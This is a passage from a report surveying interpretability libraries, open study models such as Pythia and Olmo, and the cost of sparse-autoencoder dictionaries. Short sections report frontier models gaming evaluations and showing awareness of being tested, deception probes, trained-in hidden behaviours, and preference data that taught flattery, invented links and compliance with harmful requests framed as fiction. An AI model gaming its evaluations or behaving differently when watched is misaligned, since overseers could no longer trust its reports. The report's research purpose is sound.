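Two other university libraries had also left the original code in place. David Bau's baukit (2022) is a small set of utilities for recording and editing activations on the user's own machine. Bau later co-wrote nnsight. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, released pyvene in 2024. A researcher using pyvene describes an intervention as a set of options, such as which layer to change and where the new value comes from, and the library carries it out. Wu later made a version that runs on nnsight.

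Speed is little reason to choose one of these libraries over another for small experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed nnsight, baukit, pyvene and the older TransformerLens on activation patching, using 32 sentences like the one about John and Mary. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, every library took between 0.33 and 0.36 seconds. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, compared with 6 or less for the others, probably because it had to convert the weights. It was also nearly three times slower than the others at patching GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Members of the team had written nnsight and baukit, but the patching times don't especially favour either, and the team advises people to choose by features and ease of use.

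Researchers have since built other tools on top of nnsight. INTERPRETO, a library from a group of French institutes and companies, uses nnsight to reach a model's activations. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the Technical University of Darmstadt that uses nnterp, which in turn uses nnsight. The framework combines loading, recording, intervening and evaluation, so researchers don't have to convert one library's output for the next.

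As a test, the Darmstadt group repeated parts of Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name. The same three attention heads contributed most, which suggests that the original finding didn't depend on the software. But replacing the output of all three heads with an average hardly affected the model's preference for the right name (the logit difference went from 3.484 to 3.520). Bayat Makou and colleagues say this doesn't show that the heads are necessary. The result would be consistent with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues described.

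### Large models and fast inference servers

Most of these libraries run models through Hugging Face's Transformers, which is flexible but slow. The speed hardly matters for a single pass through GPT-2 Small, but it matters a lot when a researcher wants to read activations while a model generates hundreds of long answers, especially if the model is too big for one machine.

Companies run chatbots on programs called inference servers. One of the most popular is vLLM, a free program begun at the University of California, Berkeley, which handles many requests together and can split a large model across machines. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues listed vLLM among the servers that didn't let users inspect or modify a model. A common workaround was to generate text with vLLM and then load the same model in Transformers to look at the activations.

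Some safety questions seem to require studying large models. The UK AI Security Institute's developers cite Read and colleagues (2026), who found GLM-5 (about 745 billion weights) gaming its evaluations and Kimi K2.5 (about a trillion) showing awareness that it was being evaluated. The study did not find the same behaviors in smaller models, so a researcher whose tools only supported models up to 30 billion weights could have missed both.

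The institute's answer was vLLM-Lens, an add-on for vLLM that Alan Cooney developed. It records activations from the residual stream and can add a chosen vector to them to steer the model's behaviour. The main difficulty is tracking which activations belong to which request, because vLLM combines tokens from many requests in one pass through the model. vLLM keeps a list of where each request begins and ends, and vLLM-Lens uses it to find the right activations. It can therefore steer one answer and record another in the same pass. It then compresses the recorded activations and moves them from the graphics chip (GPU) to ordinary memory, so they can be returned with the finished answer.

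Large models add another complication because vLLM has to divide them among GPUs. It can split each layer across GPUs (tensor parallelism) or assign different layers to different groups of GPUs (pipeline parallelism). With tensor parallelism, each GPU ends up with an identical copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens records only one copy but has to apply any steering to all of them to keep them identical.

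The developers compared speeds on OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights that Facebook released in 2022. Each tool generated 1,000 completions to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version (release 0.6.3) and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM alone with no recording.

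To make the comparison fair, they used default settings, followed each tool's documentation where there was any, and looked for a batch size that worked for each. For Transformers and TransformerLens, they started with 512 prompts and halved the number until the job fitted in memory. But they ran everything on Isambard, a British computing cluster, and had already tuned vLLM-Lens for it, which may have biased the results. They didn't test nnsight's remote service. They also gave no version number for TransformerLens, so the 44.8 figure may not apply to version 3. However, they thought the test might understate the benefit for real safety audits, which often mix several techniques in one batch.

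Somewhat surprisingly, the tested version of nnsight took about 30% longer than plain Transformers even though it already ran on vLLM, evidently because the code for extracting activations slowed it down. The developers attributed most of the delay to faults that the nnsight team was already fixing. In a provisional test of the corrected code, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four, so most of vLLM-Lens's 10.6-fold lead had gone.

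These ratios also can't be compared with the earlier patching times, where four libraries were almost equally fast on Llama. That test ran one short pass through the model and generated no text, whereas inference servers save most of their time when generating many long answers.

In a second test, the developers used vLLM-Lens with very large models. They ran three lie-detection probes, which are simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception, on 371 examples from a role-playing dataset. Each machine in their cluster had four Nvidia H100 GPUs.

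| Model | Weights (billions) | GPUs used | Time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

The times don't rise steadily with size, partly because the four larger models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The hardware makes more of a difference. Kimi-K2.5 took about 71 minutes of GPU time in total, compared with four for Gemma. There are no times from a rival tool to compare these with, because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory when the developers tried it on several machines. The table is good evidence that outsiders with 16 H100s can run probes on a trillion-weight model in a few minutes.

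vLLM-Lens gets its speed by doing less. It handles only the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to see a single attention head has to edit the source code. The package's own vLLM-Lens page recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to people who need more flexibility. It would be a poor choice for tracing the John and Mary circuit, but it suits probes and steering, which don't require a full account of how the model processes the information.

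The NNsight team rebuilt its vLLM support in December 2025, according to NNsight's *Releases* (2026), and the current package still includes it. IBM released vLLM Hook, which can also read and change attention patterns. The vLLM project then added its own way to save a model's internal states from selected layers. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* calls that feature a real step forward, although ProjectDMX makes a competing tool that can record more kinds of activation.

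### Neuronpedia's interp-engine

Neuronpedia also needed speed because its website runs experiments for any visitor, and slow software means tighter usage limits and smaller models. Johnny Lin released the site's internal engine, interp-engine, as open source on 31 August 2026. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, says that it normally runs on vLLM and offers 34 standard access points, named the same way for every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The engine offers many more access points than vLLM-Lens and brings the uniform names of TransformerLens to a fast server.

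Lin's announcement makes two speed claims about interp-engine. Lin reports that on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers, meaning it completes over 40 times as much work in the same time. In a demonstration where both programs ran the Jacobian Lens, one of Neuronpedia's analysis tools, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine finished the generation about seven times sooner, with the same outputs. Someone waiting for one result should expect a speedup closer to seven times. The two figures probably differ partly because handling many requests at once raises throughput but does much less for a single user.

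Both figures use Transformers as the baseline, as does the 8.1 figure for vLLM-Lens. But the models and tasks were different, so we can't conclude that interp-engine is five times faster than vLLM-Lens.

Lin's team also checked the engine's output on more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability tools. The team found wrong outputs in several of the other tools and helped fix them. Fast servers rewrite much of a model's code to gain speed, so they too may give different numbers from the original. Comparing independent tools is a good way to catch such errors, which is possible only because several groups have built them.

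### Who built the libraries and who keeps them running

Most of these libraries use the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and modify the code with very few conditions. Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight* page and Safety CLI's *Nnterp* page both list this licence. According to Ecosyste.ms, Dumas's nnterp has moved into the NDIF team's account.

| Library | First builder | Employer at the time | Current maintainer | Licence |
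|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcon | Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues | Anthropic | Internal to Anthropic | Not released |
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda | None | Jonah Larson, with Bryce Meyer | MIT |
| baukit | David Bau | Northeastern University | David Bau | Public code |
| pyvene | Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues | Mostly Stanford University | Stanford's language-processing group | Apache 2.0 |
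| nnsight | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues | Mostly Northeastern University | NDIF team | MIT |
| nnterp | Clément Dumas | ENS Paris-Saclay and MATS | Clément Dumas and the NDIF team | MIT |
| vLLM-Lens | Alan Cooney | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute | MIT |
| interp-engine | Johnny Lin and colleagues | Decode Research | Decode Research | Open source |

No frontier company built any of the seven public libraries. Anthropic supplied an influential design, and one of its former employees turned it into a tool that others could use. Universities then worked out how to wrap models and share them safely. A government institute and a nonprofit did much of the work to make the tools fast. Companies seem to have little control over what outsiders can do with this kind of infrastructure, because a researcher who has a model's weights can read or change its activations without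 its maker's help.

These builders do depend on other people's software. PyTorch began at Facebook, and almost every library in the table needs Hugging Face's code to load models. As the trouble with Transformers 4.54 shows, a routine update at one company can disrupt experiments in many labs. But Hugging Face has little reason to obstruct this research, since it distributes models from hundreds of developers, and outsiders can repair what breaks because the code is public.

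Maintenance is the weaker point because new architectures keep arriving and a few people have to add support for them. AI may make this easier. Lin's team built interp-engine with AI assistance, and Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new models. The vLLM-Lens developers found that their coding agents could add new hooks fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. If Larson's tool works well, TransformerLens will support new models sooner, but it will also rely on Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, whose internal software inspired TransformerLens.

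## Models released for study and models released for use

With a library such as TransformerLens, a researcher can examine any model whose weights are public, but only in its finished form. Wang and colleagues found the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to pick out the recipient's name. They couldn't find out when those heads developed this function or which sentences led to it, because OpenAI never released copies of the model saved during training or its training text.

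A model released for use often comes with little more than its final weights, since those are all anyone needs to run it. A model released for study also comes with checkpoints from earlier in training, known training data and, ideally, versions in several sizes that are otherwise nearly identical. These extras determine which questions a researcher can answer.

| Question | What she needs |
|---|---|
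| Which parts of the finished model produce a behaviour? | Final weights |
| How does the chat version differ from the version before chat training? | Final weights of both |
| When did a mechanism form? | Checkpoints |
| Does it form only in larger models? | Several sizes trained alike |
| Which training examples caused a behaviour? | Training data, with checkpoints or the means to retrain |

The difference also matters when researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model to test whether their tools can find it. They call the result a model organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports experiments on model organisms based on Google's Gemma and on Olmo, a fully open series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). With Olmo, the researchers could alter the original post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. With Gemma, they had only the finished model, so they added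 another round of training using Ai2's data. They found that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a model organism is, so a tool that works on a model with an added round may not work on one that learned the behaviour during the original post-training.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. It is a model for use by the definition above, but it became the standard subject for studying how models work.

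Researchers study GPT-2 Small partly because of its size. It has 144 attention heads, few enough to test one by one on a laptop. It was also available early, so it was an obvious choice when Nanda and others began writing tools for outsiders. Since then, researchers have probably chosen it mainly because so much earlier work used it. Someone with a new method can try it on the John and Mary task and compare the result with a published answer, as the Darmstadt group did. Neuronpedia also lists three releases of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, two from Joseph Bloom and one from OpenAI.

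All this makes GPT-2 Small good for checking methods, but researchers can't use it to answer many safety questions. For example, it has had no post-training, so it hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can't study that behavior in it.

### EleutherAI's Pythia

Pythia is a suite of models designed for research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found no existing suite that combined public data, checkpoints linked to the exact text the model had been trained on by that point, and a consistent design across sizes. Facebook's OPT, for example, had only two checkpoints for some of its models, and BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, had eight.

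The nonprofit EleutherAI led the project, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supplied the computing power. The team trained 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. It trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicate passages removed. For each version of the collection, the team trained all eight models on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order.

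Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training began, one after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one after every 1,000 steps. It also released software that reconstructs exactly what data a model was trained on at each step. Researchers need this because the full Pile contains slightly more text than the training run used, so a passage can be in the dataset even though the standard models were never trained on it.

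Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used one basic design for all sizes, even where common advice was to build small models differently. They also gave each model one table for turning tokens into vectors and a separate one for turning vectors into logits, because earlier work suggested this helps interpretability. To their surprise, the models still performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

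One of their own experiments used the checkpoints, the data and the range of sizes to find out when a model starts to do better on questions whose terms are common in its training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, this pattern appeared after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from the smaller models. A researcher with only the final weights might have found the pattern but could not have told when it appeared.

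In a second experiment, the team reran the last 7% or 21% of training from earlier checkpoints, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between text and behaviour, because only the pronouns had changed. In a third experiment, the team found that a passage's position in the training order doesn't affect whether a model memorises it.

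Pythia's age is now a problem. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on the MMLU exam and accepts only 2,048 tokens at a time.

### Ai2's Olmo

Ai2 is a nonprofit in Seattle with about 200 staff. *OLMo* (2024) presented Ai2's first fully open language models, along with their training data, code, checkpoints and logs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a second generation that was competitive with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of similar size. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, and a December update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement introduced version 3.1. Ai2 then released Olmo Hybrid, which replaces some of the attention layers with recurrent layers that keep a running summary of the text.

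| Release | Date | Sizes (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1 and 7 billion |
| OLMo 2 | January 2025 (paper) | 7, 13 and 32 billion |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion |
| Olmo Hybrid | March 2026 | 7 billion |
| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion |

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 in an attempt to update Pythia's approach. It has five sizes and 1,707 checkpoints, and accepts up to 64,000 tokens. On Ai2's own set of tests, the largest model averages 56.5, nearly the same as SmolLM3, a slightly larger open model trained on more than twice as much text. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, which suggests that the sizes are comparable. But 80% of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, so methods that follow information through attention heads, as in the GPT-2 experiments, will cover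 only a fifth of the layers. Pythia is still the simpler choice for that kind of work.

Outside researchers use Olmo to study both stages of training. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists studies of how models acquire and forget knowledge, and of which pretraining text leads to a behaviour. In one such project, Matlin and Chakraborty used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected an answer. They chose Olmo 3 because, as Ai2 explains, the estimates are meaningful only if the model was trained on the documents being tested.

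Even a fully open model can depend on models that are less open. For part of Olmo 3's preference data, the Ai2 team took the good answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the bad ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). A researcher can therefore trace a behavior in Olmo 3 to a particular Qwen answer, but can't trace that answer to Qwen's training data, because Alibaba hasn't published it.

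GeekWire reports that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014 and that the Fund for Science and Technology, part of the Allen estate's group of organisations, is still a major funder. In August 2025 Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia for a project that Ai2's *NSF OMAI* describes as national infrastructure for open AI models. Jon Peddie Research puts the NSF's share at $75 million and Nvidia's at $77 million in funding and equipment, over five years.

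That is a lot for a nonprofit but not for a developer of large models. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in 2026 to work on AI at the largest scale. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that such work is "really hard" inside a nonprofit and that the board has to consider whether trying to keep up is a good use of charitable money. He also said that work on Olmo would continue. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training and left the same year, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open recipes for post-training are further behind than ever, though he also met many graduate students who were building on Olmo. Small suites are one way to stay useful on a limited budget. Ai2 says that pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, and training the largest takes a week on 16 such machines.

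### The company families

Most of the other models that researchers now study come from five company families. The table shows which versions Neuronpedia hosted in October 2026.

| Family | Maker | Versions hosted | Sizes (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Google DeepMind | 2, 3 and 4 | 270 million to 31 billion |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.8 to 32 billion |
| Llama | Meta | 3.1 and 3.3 | 8 and 70 billion |
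| gpt-oss | OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4-Flash | Not listed |

Companies made 37 of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's list as of 14 October 2026. The other three are EleutherAI's smallest Pythia and two sizes of Ai2's Olmo 3.

Companies made almost all the models on the site's list, but this count exaggerates their lead somewhat because the site lists each size and chat version separately. The models come from five companies and two nonprofits. The site's staff and contributors choose which models to host, and their choices may not match what researchers use most.

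Model families from companies provide some of what a study model offers. Gemma and Qwen come in many sizes, and for some models, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the site has both the chat version and the base version from before post-training. A researcher can compare the two to see what post-training changed overall, but usually can't see the steps in between or the examples that caused the change. A company may also have trained its small and large models differently, so a difference between them may not be due to size.

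Having several model families also helps with replication. Lin and colleagues describe Zach Goldfine's draft replication of Anthropic's research on emotion concepts. Goldfine, who was still learning the field through the ARENA course, ran it on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion weights. A result that holds for models from three companies is unlikely to come from one company's training data.

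### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Goodfire has shown what a researcher can do when post-training is public too. Olmo's post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. In preference training, it then learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt to favour the one marked as better. Ai2 publishes the pairs, along with checkpoints from before and after preference training.

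In early 2026 Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used these checkpoints to study a fault in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. Before preference training, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it complied if the request also included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how they looked for the cause among 378,000 preference pairs.

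They gave 150 such requests to both checkpoints and collected the answers. They then ran each answer through the earlier checkpoint and averaged its activations over the tokens. Subtracting the refusal's average from the compliant answer's gave a direction for each request, and the mean of these was a single vector $v$ representing the change in behaviour. For each training pair $i$, they did the same with the preferred and rejected answers:

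$$d_i = \bar{h}(\text{preferred}_i) - \bar{h}(\text{rejected}_i)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is an answer's average activation. If $d_i$ points in nearly the same direction as $v$, pair $i$ probably pushed the model towards the fault. The highest-scoring pairs mostly came from crude or explicit requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one declined.

To test whether these pairs were responsible, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total, cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the highest-scoring pairs cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. The answers in the training pairs came from 20 language models, and leaving out those from the worst four cut the harmful rate by 84%. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30 in computing,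 compared with $500 to have GPT-5-mini judge them.

That study began with a known fault, but in June 2026 a larger Goodfire team tried to predict, before training a model, what it would learn. Ai2 published an account of the work in September. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, which contains about 260,000 preference pairs according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*.

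The team trained an SAE on a model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and used it to record which features were active in each answer. Single features can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the team combined features that tended to appear together into concepts. It also sorted the pairs into groups by topic, ignoring which answer the labels favoured. For topic group $B_k$ and concept $m$, it then calculated

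$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} \; - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}$$

where $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the concept appears more in the preferred answer of pair $i$ and negative if it appears more in the rejected one. Subtracting the average for all other pairs matters because preferred answers are often longer and so activate more features of every kind. A large positive $\Delta$ predicts that training will strengthen the concept on that topic.

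The team then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method, which grouped pairs by prompt topic, explained 58% ($R^2 = 0.58$).

The method also found faults that the team could trace to particular examples. Preference training made models more likely to answer harmful requests, and some of the pairs behind this presented the request as fiction. In one, the prompt told the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer, and the preferred answer played along. Another group of pairs taught the model to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, and another taught it to add links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics. The oddest group concerned a subject nobody would have thought to test for,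 fan fiction in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas.

Finding a fault was easier than fixing it. The most reliable fix for harmful answers was to adjust the reward during training:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

The reward $r$ measures how strongly the data favours answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ measures how much the answer expresses a concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. A positive $\lambda$ discourages the concept, while a negative one encourages it, for example to strengthen refusals. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Of four narrower faults, including the physics flattery and the fan fiction, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. The fan fiction persisted even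 after the team removed matching pairs. The team then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which it could search only because Ai2 had published that data too.

Refusals may also be an unusually easy case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments with Olmo 3 and Ai2's fine-tuning data in which many behaviours reappeared even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess is that no small set of examples causes these behaviours, and that training shifts the model into a general assistant-like mode. Refusal was the main exception. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, but they are a good reason not to assume that a few bad examples cause every fault.

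Only some of this work needed a fully open model. The test that gave 0.9 used Llama 3.1, whose original training data Meta has not released. The team took Meta's base weights and did the post-training itself with Ai2's data. Tracing the harmful answers therefore required public post-training data and a recipe, but not the trillions of tokens used to train the base model. A company could allow the same kind of study of its own model by publishing only its post-training data and recipe.

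### Models built to be easy to interpret

Pythia and Olmo record how a model developed, but their internals are as tangled as those of other models. OpenAI has tried training models that are simpler inside. In an ordinary model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to a great many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

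They trained the models only on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining part, called the circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron early in the model responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model uses it. When the team removed only the few parts in a circuit, performance collapsed.

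The team used a second circuit to predict a mistake. One model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is unusually good evidence for an explanation, but each circuit the team explained by hand took about a day's work and covers a very simple skill.

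Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 Small has. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. They hope instead to build a series with abilities up to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that larger models share. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two sets of activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, which became more likely to choose the other mark.

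OpenAI released the weights of all the sparse models in the study, the circuits and the code for displaying them, so a company can also release models for study. Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI on a site for browsing one of the models, but in April 2026 Lin and colleagues warned researchers that it was not yet fully validated. They also pointed to Weightpedia, where Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim were trying to explain the same model one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, see which predictions change, and check whether a short rule could describe when that weight matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a paper from the project, reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights pass its tests, far more than in the ordinary models it used for comparison, which included the smallest Pythia.

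## Trained dictionaries: what they cost and who released them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder has to learn its dictionary from the model's activations. Each dictionary fits only one place in one model, so someone has to pay to train new ones for every new model.

### Why dictionaries are expensive

An SAE consists mainly of two matrices, the encoder and the decoder. If an activation has $d$ numbers and the dictionary has $m$ features, each matrix has $d \times m$ weights. The offsets add a few more:

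$$N = 2dm + d + m \approx 2dm$$

Take Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained dictionaries of two sizes for it. The smaller size has 32,768 features, eight for every number in the activation, so one dictionary contains

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32{,}768 \approx 268 \text{ million weights}$$

The model has 32 layers, so a set of dictionaries covering the residual stream after each layer has 8.6 billion weights in total, slightly more than the model itself. With the larger dictionaries, which have 131,072 features each, the total is 34 billion. The attention and feed-forward outputs need additional dictionaries.

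For GPT-2 Small, the same ratio of eight to one gives 9.4 million weights per dictionary and 113 million for all 12 layers. The total is again close to the size of the model, but it is only 1/76 of the total for Llama. This smaller size is one reason so much early work on SAEs used GPT-2.

Each dictionary also has to learn from billions of activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 2. They ran the models over text and saved the activations to disk as 32-bit numbers. Most dictionaries learned from 8 billion tokens. For a single place in the 9-billion-weight model, where an activation has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each, that comes to

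$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 100 tebibytes. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes, roughly 200 times as much.

Saving the activations let Lieberum and colleagues train dictionaries with different settings without running the model again for each one. They estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as producing them again. The disks then became a bottleneck, because a single training run on the 9-billion-weight model needed more than a gibibyte of data per second. The team set up servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs.

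Training one dictionary with 131,072 features took about a day on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. The chips processed each batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, and the eight billion activations used for training made nearly 2 million batches. The team trained several versions of the dictionary for each of 126 places in Gemma 2 9B, three in each of the model's 42 layers.

Adding features raises the cost faster than one might expect. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs of many sizes at OpenAI. For GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. The work per token grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so the total computing cost $C$ follows

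$$C \propto n \times n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

By this estimate, training a dictionary with ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much compute. The team points out that the trend must stop holding at some size, because otherwise each feature would eventually get almost no data.

Some of the money can also be spent on features that stop activating. In OpenAI's tests, this happened to up to 90% of features when the team took no precautions. With better starting values and an extra training term that reactivates idle features, only 7% were dead in its largest SAE, which had 16 million features.

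### The first public dictionaries

Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 Small in early 2024, while working independently. They are among the oldest dictionaries on Neuronpedia. He then released a set for studying feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrower ones.

Bloom's library, SAELens, probably mattered more than either set. Researchers use it to train SAEs and to load SAEs trained by others. Without a common library, each builder could save the weights in a different format or scale the activations differently, and users would have to work out the details. Its current maintainer, David Chanin, also adapts it to other builders' releases. Neuronpedia credits this support in its announcement of SAEs by two individuals and by Alibaba (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

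OpenAI published its own GPT-2 Small SAEs in June 2024, along with the training code. These used TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of features active, so researchers don't have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. Other releases, including Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, adopted the design. OpenAI also let outsiders browse its 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 in a viewer.

Outsiders had good dictionaries only for small models until Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024. It includes dictionaries of two sizes for each of three places in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, which have 26 and 42 layers. That makes 408 dictionaries, and the team added a few for selected layers of the 27-billion-weight model. The team released more than 2,000 in total, counting versions that differ only in how many features are active at once.

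Lieberum and colleagues report that training their dictionaries took more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, or about 15% as much as training Google's Gemma 2 9B. Few universities could have obtained that much. The team says that high training costs had limited research outside industry and that it released the dictionaries to make more ambitious projects easier.

A university group nevertheless released a comparable suite within months. Llama Scope, from Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, has 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with four types in each of 32 layers and two sizes of each type. By the formula above, they contain about 172 billion weights. The group also published its software for training and displaying SAEs, and says it wanted to save others from training the same dictionaries again.

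### Larger models and chat versions

Most of these dictionaries were for base models, but safety researchers often care more about the chat versions.

Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and for Llama 3.3 70B, whose chat version appears on Neuronpedia. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains that they came from Ember, the company's commercial service for inspecting and steering models. Goodfire had therefore already trained them for its own business.

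Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger release. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind says the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and that the dictionaries total more than a trillion weights.

To save work on the chat models, the team started with the finished dictionaries for the base models and trained them further on answers that Gemma's chat versions had written to public sets of user prompts. Earlier experiments at the company had suggested that most of a base model's features remain in its chat version.

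The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders, the design that gave the best graphs in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. Because each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, the decoder needs a separate block of weights for each pair of layers. For a model with $L$ layers, the number of blocks is

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a full cross-layer transcoder for it needs 351 blocks, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. The team used software that skips inactive features to keep the computation manageable, but trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind warns that tracing circuits with the wider transcoders can also take users a lot of computation, and suggests using the narrowest ones for large models.

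In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which contains 14 groups of SAEs for seven models with up to 35 billion weights. Each group covers the residual stream at every layer of one model, which makes 544 dictionaries with about 253 billion weights in all. Unlike Google, Alibaba trained its SAEs only on base models, except for Qwen3.5-27B, where it used the chat version.

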